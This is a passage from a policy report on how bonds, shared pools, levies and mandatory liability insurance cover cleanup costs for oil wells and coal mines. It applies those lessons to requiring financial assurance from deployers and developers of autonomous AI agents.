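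The small firms may have reacted so strongly because the rule required a much larger bond per well from them. A $25,000 blanket bond for five wells comes to $5,000 a well, about what Texas was paying to plug one. A firm with 1,000 wells needed a $250,000 bond, or $250 a well. The study is therefore good evidence about bonding small operators, but it is little evidence of how a large company would respond to a bond that covered its full cleanup costs.

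### How a sale can shed liability

The sales in Texas mostly moved wells to stronger firms. Without an adequate bond, owners have a reason to sell to weaker ones. Suppose a well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $50,000 to plug. A large company that expects to pay for the plugging would be $20,000 worse off if it kept the well. A small company with only $10,000 to lose can collect the $30,000, pay it out to its owners as it comes in, and then walk away. After losing its $10,000, it expects to be $20,000 better off.

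The two companies can therefore gain a combined $40,000 from a sale, even if the buyer runs the well no better than the seller did. If the price is $5,000, the seller is $25,000 better off than if it had kept the well, and the buyer makes $15,000. The public loses the same $40,000, because somebody must plug the well and only $10,000 is left to pay for it.

A large company may also sell an old well simply because some small firms specialise in low-producing wells and, with lower overheads, can run them more cheaply. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines both explanations using 1992–2023 records from California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. These states produce roughly 45% of American oil and gas, and about 20,000 to 30,000 of their wells change hands each year, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas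 companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, excluding internal reorganisations and large corporate mergers. Wells with low expected revenue sell more often than valuable ones, and they tend to go to firms smaller than the seller. Both explanations predict this pattern, so what happens to the wells after the sale is more useful evidence.

The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that, among wells that no longer produce, those that changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The buyer's size matters a good deal. Compared with wells that stayed with a large firm, those that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to be plugged, those that went from one small firm to another were about 13 points less likely, and those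 that stayed with a small firm were about 4 points less likely.

Some of these sales probably made production cheaper. Transferred wells were more likely to keep producing, although their total output was about the same as other wells'. The study cannot rule out that sellers disposed of wells with hidden problems that any owner would have been slow to fix. It controls for age, depth, past production and other likely influences on plugging, and separately examines wells sold just after large mergers. Armitage told Resources for the Future that the analysis "doesn't perfectly isolate the causal impact" of a sale, but that the different tests gave consistent results.

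### Making the bond follow the well

A bond for the full $50,000 would remove the artificial profit in the example. The buyer would forfeit the $50,000 if it left the well unplugged, so the well would be worth minus $20,000 to it, the same as to the seller. A sale would still make sense if the buyer could run the well more cheaply. If it could earn $45,000 rather than $30,000, the well would be worth minus $5,000 to it, and the seller would gain by paying it $10,000 to take the well.

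The buyer's bond has to be in place before the seller is released. In Texas, the commission may not approve a transfer until the buyer has adequate security, and the seller's security remains in force until then (Texas Natural Resources Code, *Section 91.107*). The rule also covers transfers between companies with the same owner. But blanket bonds weaken the protection. A firm with 20 wells that buys 70 more stays within the same $50,000 band, so its existing bond may meet the requirement, and the purchase would then add no security.

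California went further with AB 1167. Since January 2024, the law has required anyone who acquires a low-producing well to post a bond for the full cost of plugging it and restoring the site. Schuwerk reports in *The Impact of California's Orphan Well Prevention Act* that transfers of such wells fell from over 1,300 in the first half of 2023 to six in all of 2024. Before the law, about 60% of the wells transferred were producing nothing. The think tank Carbon Tracker, which published the analysis, reports that the buyers were on average less than half the sellers' size and that some had never operated a well in California.

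Schuwerk regards the near halt in sales as a success because the sales it prevented were risky. The oil industry objects that the law has also kept wells from operators able to look after them. The California Assembly's *AB 2716* (2026), an analysis of a bill to relax the rule, notes that bonding companies were becoming reluctant to write these bonds in California. The bond is working as intended if these companies avoid small buyers because they are likely to go bankrupt, but it also prevents useful sales if the companies avoid them because they cannot tell good operators from bad. Six transfers in a year seem too few for the bond to have stopped only harmful sales, though the count alone does not prove that it stopped useful ones.

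The law also left two gaps. It added no security for wells owners kept, so a company that could no longer sell an old well could leave it idle with only the small bond it already had. It also did not cover the sale of a whole company. When California Resources Corporation acquired Aera Energy in 2024 by buying its shares, the regulator decided that no new bond was due because Aera was still the operator of its wells. The later purchase of Berry Petroleum would have required a bond of around $576 million if the law had applied, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2461* (2026). That bill, which the Assembly was considering in May 2026, would require a bond whenever control of a well changes, including through a sale of shares.

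### From wells to agents

Small operators respond when they have to put up money in advance, and this is the finding most likely to apply to autonomous agents. The Texas firms that changed most were those with the least to lose in a lawsuit, and many small deployers of agents are in the same position. Bonds might also move risky work to larger companies. Large oil producers in Texas had better safety records than small ones, but nobody has shown that this is true of large deployers of agents.

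Texas could measure the results of its bond requirement because an unplugged well stays where it is and the commission knows who last operated it. Boomhower matched every orphan well in the database to an operator. Blowouts were much harder to trace because only half of the records included a drilling permit number. Most harm from agents is closer to a blowout in this respect. If an agent deletes a company's data, the company may not know whose agent did it, and it may not even notice if an agent copies the data. Without a reliable count of incidents for each deployer, a regulator could not tell whether bonds were reducing harm, and a surety would have little basis for charging careful deployers less.

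The commission could also withhold an operator's licence. Every oil and gas producer in Texas must file with the commission each year, and an operator cannot move its wells to another state to avoid the bond. A deployer needs no licence to start an agent and can run it on a server in another country. Regulators would therefore need another way to enforce a bond requirement for agents.

The cost of plugging a well is uncertain, but an engineer can estimate it from the well's depth, age and condition. There is no comparable way to estimate the harm an agent might do. The same software might destroy $50,000 of records in one job and, with access to different systems, do $10 million of damage in the next. The closest equivalent to plugging a well is retiring an agent, which involves switching it off and cancelling its passwords and spending authority. A regulator could define that duty, check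 that it was met and set a bond for it, but most of the harm described so far came from agents that were still in use.

Agents would also be easier to transfer than wells. A company could move its riskiest agents to a poorly funded buyer, as some well owners appear to have done with their wells, and keep a working copy. A rule like the one in Texas would not be enough, because copying an agent involves no transfer for the regulator to approve. Each new operator would need its own bond before running the agent, and the amount would have to rise with the number of copies in use.

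## Why reclamation bonds fall short of cleanup costs

A bond protects the public only if it is large enough and somebody can pay it. American coal regulators, who have required bonds nationwide since 1977, have had trouble meeting both conditions. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) counted more than 450 bonds that operators forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. Outside states with shared bond pools, the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators had not yet determined the cost of the rest.

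Boyd surveyed American rules for mines, wells, landfills and ships in 2001 and found that they significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery. But some required too little money, and others accepted guarantees that let the polluter avoid paying.

### How coal bonding works

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, an operator that wants a permit must submit plans for mining and restoring the site. The regulator, usually a state agency under federal supervision, estimates what the restoration would cost if it had to do the work itself, and the bond must cover that amount.

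The operator gets the bond back in stages. The act allows the regulator to release 60% once the operator has refilled the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage. The regulator can release more once new plants are established, but keeps the last part until they have grown successfully for five years, or ten in drier areas. Staged release gives the operator a reason to finish each stage, but the smaller remaining bond may not cover a problem that appears late.

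After a default, the regulator may let the surety restore the site instead of paying out the bond. The operator still owes any cleanup costs the bond doesn't cover, but federal officials told GAO that demanding more money from a struggling company might put it out of business.

Even a careful system can produce bad estimates of cleanup costs. In 2010, the federal surface mining office reviewed bond calculations in 23 states. In ten of them, it sampled at least one permit whose bond it could not confirm was adequate. Pennsylvania had not based its figures on the actual size of the pits, and Kentucky had left out the cost of moving equipment to the site.

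Regulators can correct a low estimate while the operator still has money. When the federal office found that inflation and omitted costs had left the bond for a mine on Navajo land $5.7 million short, the operator paid. Utah recalculated a bond in 2014, two years after the mine closed and a year after its owner filed for bankruptcy. The state asked for about $195,000 on top of the existing $445,000 and never received it. Luckily, the state still expected the original bond to be enough.

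### Federal wells and the flat minimum

For oil and gas wells on federal land, the Bureau of Land Management starts from a flat minimum rather than a site-by-site estimate. Until 2024, a company could cover all its federal wells in one state with a $25,000 bond, or all its federal wells nationwide with a $150,000 bond. The $25,000 minimum dated from 1951, when that amount was worth roughly $300,000 in today's money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, cites the bureau's finding that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, at $671 a well.

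Cleanup costs about a hundred times as much as the bond covers. Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, found that cleanup averaged roughly $67,000 a site across about 2,150 orphaned well sites in six states. Five sites cost only $1,000 each and nine cost more than $1 million, so no single bond amount per well would suit them all.

In 2024, the bureau abolished nationwide bonds and raised the minimum to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. At the average cost, $500,000 would pay to clean up seven wells, so a company with 100 wells in one state could still meet the new minimum with a bond that covers about 7% of its cleanup costs.

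Many operators may never have to meet even that requirement. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved the deadline for increasing existing statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 2027. The bureau has also proposed returning to the old minimums, which would cut the statewide figure to $25,000, according to its *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules*, and took comments until 24 August 2026. House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the wider package of changes failed to protect taxpayers and private landowners.

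The Bureau of Land Management's proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that low minimums are safe because the bureau can raise individual bonds when it reviews them. Under current policy, the bureau reviews risky companies more closely and requires a full bond from any operator with more than half its wells idle. In principle, a bond based on a review is better than any flat minimum. But reviews come every five years, and a company that looks healthy at one may be bankrupt before the next. A high minimum provides some money even when the review comes too late, as it did in Utah.

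Raimi and Cilento estimate that plugging the wells cost about $145 million in total and produced benefits of only $30 million to $40 million, mostly through higher property values. If they are right, a full-cost bond would sometimes enforce work that costs more than it is worth. They warn that their data are limited, and Boomhower's much higher estimate of the damage from an orphan well would justify plugging the average site. Even if the benefits are as low as Raimi and Cilento estimate, relaxing the plugging duty for harmless wells would make more sense than keeping bonds small, because small bonds also let operators leave leaking wells unplugged.

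### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The 1977 act lets states accept a coal company's own promise to pay, known as a self-bond. GAO compared federal rules for coal, other minerals, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only the rules for surface coal mining still allowed self-bonds.

To qualify for self-bonding, coal operators needed, among other conditions, an A credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million. Their self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of their tangible net worth in the country. Virginia, which no longer accepts self-bonds, once required only an annual statement showing a net worth of $1 million, according to the Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*.

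The test had several weaknesses. It relied on past accounts, which could still look healthy after coal prices had fallen. A sound subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was in trouble and might later drain its assets. State regulators often did not know what a company had promised elsewhere, so they could not reliably apply the one-quarter limit. The federal office wrote the rules in 1983 so that regulators would not have to hire financial experts, but by 2018 its officials told GAO that large coal companies had become too complex to assess without them.

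Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Together they had about $2 billion in self-bonds. In 2015 Wyoming found that Alpha had stopped meeting the conditions and told it to back $411 million of self-bonded cleanup with another kind of bond, but Alpha went bankrupt without doing so.

The law then required Alpha to find another bond or stop mining and restore the land. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond, because a working mine would at least earn money for the cleanup. The state held off enforcement in return for a $61 million claim that would rank ahead of other creditors if Alpha were liquidated. The claim covered about 15% of the self-bond, and Wyoming might have recovered little or none of the rest.

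The companies stayed in business, and regulators avoided the loss. Alpha replaced its self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after Wyoming's order. The Interior Department reported in October 2017 that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. But avoiding the loss had depended on creditors agreeing to keep the companies in business, and a bond should protect the public from that kind of uncertainty.

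In August 2016, the federal office advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but it withdrew the advice the next year. In 2017, eight states still held about $1.2 billion in self-bonds. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding, as the Bureau of Land Management had done in 2001 for hardrock mines, such as gold and copper mines. The bureau had reasoned that a company strong enough to guarantee itself should have little trouble getting another form of assurance. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reports that a group representing western landowners made a similar case for coal in 2018.

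The argument against self-bonding seems right, because self-bonding saves a strong company a modest fee but exposes the public to a large loss if the company weakens. Self-guarantees would be even harder to justify in the waste business. Boyd cites an Environmental Protection Agency study of 40 medium-sized landfill companies, 37 of which had closure obligations larger than their net worth.

### West Virginia's shared pool

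Some states let operators post bonds for less than the full cleanup cost, then cover the difference from a common fund. In West Virginia, a 2001 law set bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre. Coal companies also pay 27.9 cents on each ton they mine, mostly to clean up sites that other companies abandon.

The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *WV Department of Environmental Protection Division of Mining & Reclamation* (2021) compared the cost of restoring forfeited sites with the bond money the state had collected for them up to August 2019.

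| Type of permit | Restoration cost | Bond money collected | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mines | $93.7 million | $3.5 million | 3.8% |
| Surface mines | $202.6 million | $17.1 million | 8.4% |
| Prospecting | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | 6.1% |
| Roads, waste sites and plants | $61.0 million | $6.5 million | 10.6% |
| All permits | $358.7 million | $27.2 million | 7.6% |

A pool can work with small bonds if enough other money comes in. In March 2021, West Virginia's funds held about $190 million, while an actuary expected existing permits to cost them $496.7 million over 20 years. The state's tax on mined coal had to cover much of the difference, but it raises less when companies mine less coal, which is also when more of them are likely to fail. At West Virginia's 2023 output of 76.1 million tons, the tax would raise about $21 million a year.

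The pool has not run out of cash, but some of its cleanup has been very slow. At the 512 sites where land restoration is complete, work began a median of 67 months after forfeiture, and in one case almost 29 years after. The state's own limit was 180 days. Delay keeps money in the fund longer, but the sites can go on polluting and the work gets more expensive.

The flat tax also gives a company little reason to be careful, since a ton from a well-run mine is taxed the same as a ton from a bad one. West Virginia reduced the bonds of companies that had won awards for good restoration, and one award could lower the bond at every site a company owned. Two companies with these discounts later forfeited 41 permits. The auditor examined nine of them and found that the state had collected $952,880 in bonds and spent $4.5 million on cleanup.

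The forfeiture figures also left out many weak mines. Companies could ask to leave a mine inactive, but they were generally supposed to post a bond for the full cleanup cost if they wanted to exceed the normal time limit. Only five of the 61 permits past the limit had such a bond. The auditor estimated the shortfall on the other 56 at about $279 million, assuming that bonds would cover 10% of the cost, as they had in the past.

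The outlook has improved since the audit. According to the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *2024 West Virginia Annual Evaluation Report*, a 2023 actuarial study projected that the funds would remain solvent on a cash basis until 2043. Cash-basis solvency means the state should be able to pay each bill as it falls due, but it doesn't require the state to already hold enough for every site it might inherit. Rogers (2026), the environment department's finance chief, told the governor that the main fund held $16.0 million and a separate water treatment fund held $207.9 million at the end of September 2025.

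Any such forecast depends on knowing how much reclamation work is left. When the federal government conditionally approved the pool in 1981, it asked for an actuarial study to show that the pool's income would cover the demands on it (Federal Register, 2001). A federally approved rule has required the state to keep a database of the reclamation liabilities at its coal mines only since August 2025, according to a later Federal Register notice.

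Ohio now lets applicants post a full-cost bond instead of relying on its bond pool, according to PolicyRisk's *OSM Greenlights More West Virginia Mining Bond Updates*. This could improve protection at individual mines, but it might weaken the pool. Financially strong companies have the most reason to leave because they can buy surety bonds cheaply, and their departure would leave weaker companies to support one another.

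### A surety too important to call on

Sureties issue about 97% of West Virginia's coal bonds by value. In March 2021, one of them, Indemnity National Insurance Company, had issued about $620 million, or 66.9% of the total.

A year earlier, the mining company ERP Environmental Fund had laid off its entire staff and abandoned its sites. It had 111 permits and about $123 million in bonds, most or all of them from Indemnity. The state asked a court to appoint a receiver to run ERP instead of revoking the permits and demanding the bond money. It warned that forfeiture risked "potentially bankrupting the Defendant's principal surety" and overwhelming the state's own fund.

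The surety's finances explain the state's caution. Federal rules let Indemnity issue a single bond of up to about $7.3 million, a tenth of its capital and surplus, without sharing the risk. That implies capital and surplus of about $73 million, well below the total value of ERP's bonds and less than an eighth of the value of Indemnity's West Virginia coal bonds. Collateral from the coal companies and reinsurance may have reduced its exposure. But most of its larger customers in the state had been through bankruptcy, and a fall in coal prices could have hurt many of them at once.

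If Indemnity had failed, healthy mining companies would also have lost their bonds and had to find a new surety at short notice. Yet the state kept approving Indemnity's bonds, and their total value rose from about $450 million to $620 million in the year after the state's warning.

By the time of the audit, sales and forfeitures had reduced ERP's bonds to $83 million. The auditor suggested that restoring its remaining sites could cost $830 million. That is probably too high, because it assumes that bonds cover a tenth of the cost, an average that includes old sites bonded at only $1,000 an acre. The state's bonds now average $2,882 an acre, and the actuary put future costs at $6,355 an acre for surface mines and $16,715 for underground ones. If ERP's bonds matched the state average, its sites would cost between about $180 million and $480 million to restore. Costs in the upper half of that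 range would still have exhausted both the bonds and the state's $190 million.

Smaller sureties have failed elsewhere. Alabama held $760,000 in bonds from an insolvent surety and had recovered $127,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another. The West Virginia Legislature has since stated in *West Virginia Code §33-61-2* that the state would benefit from a stable private insurer for mining bonds. A second large insurer would help most if it also covered other industries or regions, because one that relied on the same coal companies could fail at the same time as Indemnity.

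### Polluted water and costs without an end date

Mining can expose minerals that turn water acidic for decades. The 1977 act forbids regulators to approve a coal mine if they expect it to cause long-term water pollution, so, as GAO points out, the original bond includes nothing for treating it. If pollution appears anyway, the regulator must ask for more money, often when the mine is nearly exhausted and the company has little income left.

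Because sureties avoid such open-ended promises, some regulators use trust funds, which can pay for treatment indefinitely from their investment income. Suppose a treatment plant costs $100,000 a year to run, in today's dollars. A fund that earns 4% above inflation needs $2.5 million to run it forever, while one that earns 2% needs $5 million. Slightly overestimating future returns can leave the fund far short, so somebody has to keep checking it.

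Pennsylvania lets operators set up such trusts, and the federal office allows them in Tennessee, where it regulates coal mining directly. In West Virginia, three trusts for sites belonging to Lexington Coal Company held $11.5 million in June 2024. The state compares their value with the expected cost of treatment, and it can ask the company for more if they fall short and must return any excess. These adjustments keep the amount up to date, but the state still depends on Lexington to make up a shortfall.

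### What the industry says

Mining and drilling companies object that large bonds divert money from production. The Bureau of Land Management now agrees and says that high minimum bonds can reduce drilling. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, the bureau acknowledged that small operators faced serious financial barriers under the 2024 rule and that the surety market did not remove them.

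How much this matters depends on the kind of bond a company can get. At the rates Tawil gives for mining bonds in the 1980s and 1990s, a $500,000 surety bond would cost about $1,900 to $17,500 a year, a small expense for a company with dozens of productive wells. But a newcomer that must provide full collateral loses the use of the whole $500,000, so the rule could exclude some careful small companies. Lost production harms society only if the well would have earned enough to pay for its own cleanup.

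The sums are much larger offshore. Raimi and Cilento cite estimates for the Gulf of $675,000 to decommission a well in shallow water and an average of $25 million in deep water. In April 2024, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore leases, issued a rule that it expected to bring in $6.9 billion of additional financial assurance, mainly from companies without strong credit ratings. Louisiana, Texas, Mississippi and industry groups sued, arguing in part that the rule would hurt smaller producers even though earlier owners of a lease often remain liable for its cleanup. In May 2025, the Interior Department announced it would revise the rule.

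An earlier owner's liability is valuable if that owner is a large oil company, and requiring a full bond as well may be wasteful. The liability offers much less protection if the earlier owner has also gone bankrupt. A regulator could count a solvent former owner's liability toward the cleanup cost and require a bond for the rest.

### Levies in Western Australia and Queensland

Western Australia largely replaced its mining bonds with a levy, which became compulsory in July 2014. Each year, most operators pay 1% of the estimated cost of restoring the land they have disturbed into the Mining Rehabilitation Fund. The state calculates that cost from standard rates per hectare. An operator with an estimated cost of A$40 million pays A$400,000 a year and does not have to set aside the rest.

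The fund had its first serious test in 2015, when the owner of the Ellendale diamond mine went into liquidation and left the site to the state. The fund gave the government money to manage the site, so other miners shared the cost through the levy. A bond would have provided money specifically for Ellendale, but it would also have tied up much more of the owner's capital.

The levy works like an insurance premium. At 1% a year, it covers the expected cost of abandonment if mines accounting for about 1% of total cleanup costs fail each year and the state recovers nothing. A few large failures in the same year could still empty the fund. The levy also gives operators some incentive to restore land as they mine, because doing so lowers the next year's payment. But a company that abandons its mine has no deposit to lose, so the levy gives it less reason than a full bond would to finish the cleanup.

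Queensland's scheme, which began in 2019, separates mines by risk. Safer operators pay between 0.5% and 2.75% of their estimated restoration costs into a pool each year, with higher rates for higher risk. The riskiest must still provide a surety bond or cash. This avoids one of West Virginia's main mistakes, because an operator that is likely to fail cannot rely on the pool. But it requires the state to judge companies' finances well, which American regulators struggled to do with self-bonds.

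### Setting, revising and guaranteeing the amount

The regulator needs to base bond amounts on actual cleanup costs. Operators benefit from a low figure, and legislators may set one and then leave it unchanged, as West Virginia's did in 2001. The regulator can check its estimates against the cleanup costs at every forfeited site. If contractors regularly charge twice the estimate, it can raise the bonds for similar sites that are still operating.

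Reviewing bonds every few years is useful but can miss a company's decline. A regulator could also review the bond whenever a site falls idle, changes owner or loses its customers, and collect most of any increase while prices are high and the company is profitable. If the regulator waits until an operator is close to bankruptcy, it has to choose, as Wyoming did, between closing the mine and letting it run without a bond.

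No operator should be able to guarantee itself for the full amount, however strong its finances look when it applies. Outside guarantors need limits too. The West Virginia auditor recommended limiting both the size of any one bond a surety can issue and the total value of its bonds in the state. A limit tied to the surety's capital would have stopped Indemnity's coal bonds from growing so large that the state was afraid to claim on them.

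## Mandatory liability insurance

An operator that cannot post a $10 million bond may still be able to pay the yearly premium on $10 million of liability cover. Mandatory insurance can therefore admit small operators that a bond requirement would exclude, and still provide money to compensate their victims. Whether it also makes operators careful depends largely on how much the insurer can find out about them.

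### Requiring assets or requiring cover

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares two rules for people who may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Under a pure asset requirement, people must have a minimum amount of wealth to carry on the activity. The more common rule lets them cover any shortfall with liability insurance.

An asset requirement keeps out the poorest injurers, who take the least care. Shavell shows that requiring some minimum level of assets is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the monitoring example, an unmonitored agent's expected harm is $200,000 a year, so a minimum is worthwhile if the average value of such an agent's work is less than $200,000 a year.

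The best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm. Suppose the government requires assets of $10 million and is considering admitting operators with $9.9 million. An operator of that size would monitor its agent and would expect to bear $159,000 of the $160,000 that a monitored agent costs society each year. At worst, if admitted, the operator would run the agent for work worth slightly over $159,000, a net loss to society of less than $1,000 a year. But if the work is worth $300,000, excluding the operator deprives society of a net gain of $140,000 a year.

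Requiring insurance instead of assets lets the government set a higher minimum without excluding as many people. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to consider much more of the $10,000 expected harm. A $500,000 asset requirement would exclude this person.

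If insurers can observe care, they can charge careful customers less, and Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement then does better than the best asset requirement. The right amount of cover may still be less than the full harm, because some people could not afford the premium even though their gain from the activity would exceed the harm they were expected to cause. Businesses can usually borrow against their future earnings, so Shavell would require full cover from them.

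He limits this conclusion to firms that harm outsiders. If the victims are a firm's own customers, compulsory insurance tends to do more harm than good, because customers who know about a risk will pay less for the service. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers than for one that loses its own customer's files.

If insurers cannot observe how careful people are, neither rule is always better. Compulsory insurance still makes people pay for more of the risk they create, but it can also make them less careful.

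### Cover for a $10 million accident

Suppose the law requires every operator to hold a $10 million policy, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Monitoring the agent costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the insurer can check that the operator is monitoring the agent, monitoring lowers the premium from $200,000 to $100,000, so the operator pays for it. If the insurer cannot check, it assumes there is no monitoring and charges $200,000 either way, so the operator would save nothing by paying for it.

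The table shows how two strictly liable operators would respond to different rules.

| Rule | Operator with $2 million | Operator with $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Runs the agent if the work is worth over $40,000 a year; does not monitor | Runs it if the work is worth over $140,000; monitors |
| Assets of at least $7 million | Cannot run the agent | Runs it if the work is worth over $140,000; monitors |
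| $10 million policy, insurer can check monitoring | Runs it if the work is worth over $160,000; monitors | Runs it if the work is worth over $160,000; monitors |
| $10 million policy, insurer cannot check | Runs it if the work is worth over $200,000; does not monitor | Runs it if the work is worth over $200,000; does not monitor |

Insurance improves the behaviour of the operator with $2 million even when the insurer cannot observe whether operators monitor their agents. This operator did not monitor its agent before it was insured, and with insurance it stops running the agent for work worth only $50,000. The operator with $8 million behaves worse. It used to monitor because it had a lot to lose, and full cover removes that reason, so the expected harm from its agent doubles.

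A government can avoid most of this damage by requiring cover only for the amount the operator lacks, as most of the laws Shavell examined do. The operator with $8 million would buy about $2 million of cover and keep nearly all its own money at stake. Monitoring would still save the operator almost $80,000 a year.

The premium can slightly weaken the incentive to take care, because money already paid to an insurer can't be lost in an accident. Without insurance, an operator with $6.03 million saves $60,300 a year by monitoring, just enough to justify the cost. If it must pay a premium of about $81,000 for the cover it lacks, it has only $5.95 million left to lose. Monitoring then saves it $59,500 a year, so it stops monitoring. Shavell uses a similarly close case, in which a precaution costs 2.49 and prevents a loss of 2.50, to prove that an asset requirement can do better than compulsory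 insurance. The proof is sound, but the effect matters only for operators that were barely willing to take care before paying the premium.

### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) assumes instead that care makes accidents less harmful. Backups and spending limits are examples of this kind of care for autonomous agents.

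Suppose the backups in the earlier example, which halve the harm from a $10 million accident but leave its chance at 2%, cost $60,000 a year. An operator with $7 million could pay for a $5 million accident in full. But without backups it expects to lose $140,000 a year, and with them it expects to pay $160,000, which is $60,000 for the backups and $100,000 in damages. It therefore goes without. Only operators with at least $8 million buy the backups. In Kim and Koh's notation the threshold is

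h(x\*) + x\*/p

where x\* is the cost of proper care, h(x\*) is the harm that remains with proper care, and p is the chance of an accident. Everyone below the threshold takes no care at all, whereas in Shavell's model care rises gradually with assets.

This can justify a much stricter requirement. If a careful operator would cause $5 million of harm, requiring $5 million of assets may not be enough, because operators with only that much would not be careful. Kim and Koh show that the best policy may be to ban everyone below the threshold. In the example, operators with just under $8 million run the agent only if the work is worth about $160,000 or more. If the work of those who run it is worth less than $200,000 on average, they do more harm than good, and the regulator should require the full $8 million. Shavell, by contrast, would always admit some operators slightly too poor to pay in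 full.

Kim and Koh also find that the required total should be higher when operators can meet it with insurance, and that society is better off with insurance as long as the insurance itself does not reduce care. Insurance may suit safeguards such as backups and spending limits particularly well, because an insurer can probably check for them more easily than it can judge how well a developer trained a model.

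### When insurers make their customers safer

In these models, an insurer either can or cannot observe how much care a customer takes. Real insurers also choose how closely to monitor. They can inspect a customer, set conditions, require the customer to pay part of each claim, or refuse to sell a policy. Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these measures prevent more harm than the coverage encourages.

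To predict such an effect, Trout first asks how far firms' care falls short without insurance. Firms may take too little care because they cannot pay for the harm, expect the government to rescue them, underestimate rare disasters or are racing their competitors. Customers often punish a company that sells faulty products, so insurers can add little in those cases. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm third parties.

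Trout notes that competition can discourage insurers from addressing the shortfall. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that hasn't paid for the improvement can offer that customer a lower price. Trout credits this point to Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). He also cites them for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through box-ticking. They accept, however, that specialised insurers can be effective. A mandate may also help, because it prevents customers from dropping their insurance once they have become safer.

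Trout applies the test to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. He expects little from a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and deployers would carry about $100 million of cover and insurers could exclude catastrophes. Several insurers would compete for the business, do limited research, and wait for claims data to set their prices.

He prefers a mandate that would require only the few leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophic risks, but for $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or system-wide failures from the mass use of agents. A developer could not insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its parent. That ban closes the same loophole as a ban on self-bonds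 in mining, since a captive often depends on its parent's money and has no reason to defy its parent over safety.

Insurers do not sell cover on this scale for AI catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail for limits well above $500 million, and wants the government to push developers to form their own insurer.

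Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, so he has a professional interest in wider use of AI insurance. But AIUC did not fund the research, and his preferred mandate would give most of the business to a new institution. The proposal has a more serious weakness in that it ignores small deployers, such as the consultant with $50,000 whose agent could do $10 million of damage. Limited assets distort the consultant's incentives far more than Google's. Trout opposes a broad mandate mainly because of what it would fail to do about catastrophes, which does not show that small deployers should go uninsured.

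### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have already tried to price one fast-changing software risk, cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to reduce policyholders' overall exposure to attack.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. The data they did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected surge in ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

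Insurers also learned little about their customers' precautions. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up safeguards such as encryption. Customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company gained little by improving its security. Insurers could not always learn from their own claims either, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it helped somebody sue.

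This is close to Shavell's case in which insurers cannot observe care. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulties with agents, possibly worse, because agents do so many things and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to provide good data.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers' requirements with raising security standards across industry. By contrast, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) found that most damage from malicious cyber activity was uninsured and that companies had not applied the cyber insurance market's lessons to their security operations. Schwarcz and Wolff describe in more detail how insurers worked, and their account explains why requirements that looked good on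 paper might have changed little.

Trout replies that insurers can insist on a precaution even if they cannot price it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. He adds that crude premiums still influence how much risky activity a firm takes on. The $10 million example supports this, since even a flat premium of $200,000 stops the operator with $2 million from running its agent for work worth little. But because the insurer cannot tell which agents ought to run, the premium also stops an operator that would have monitored its agent for work worth $180,000, even though that work would have been worth doing.

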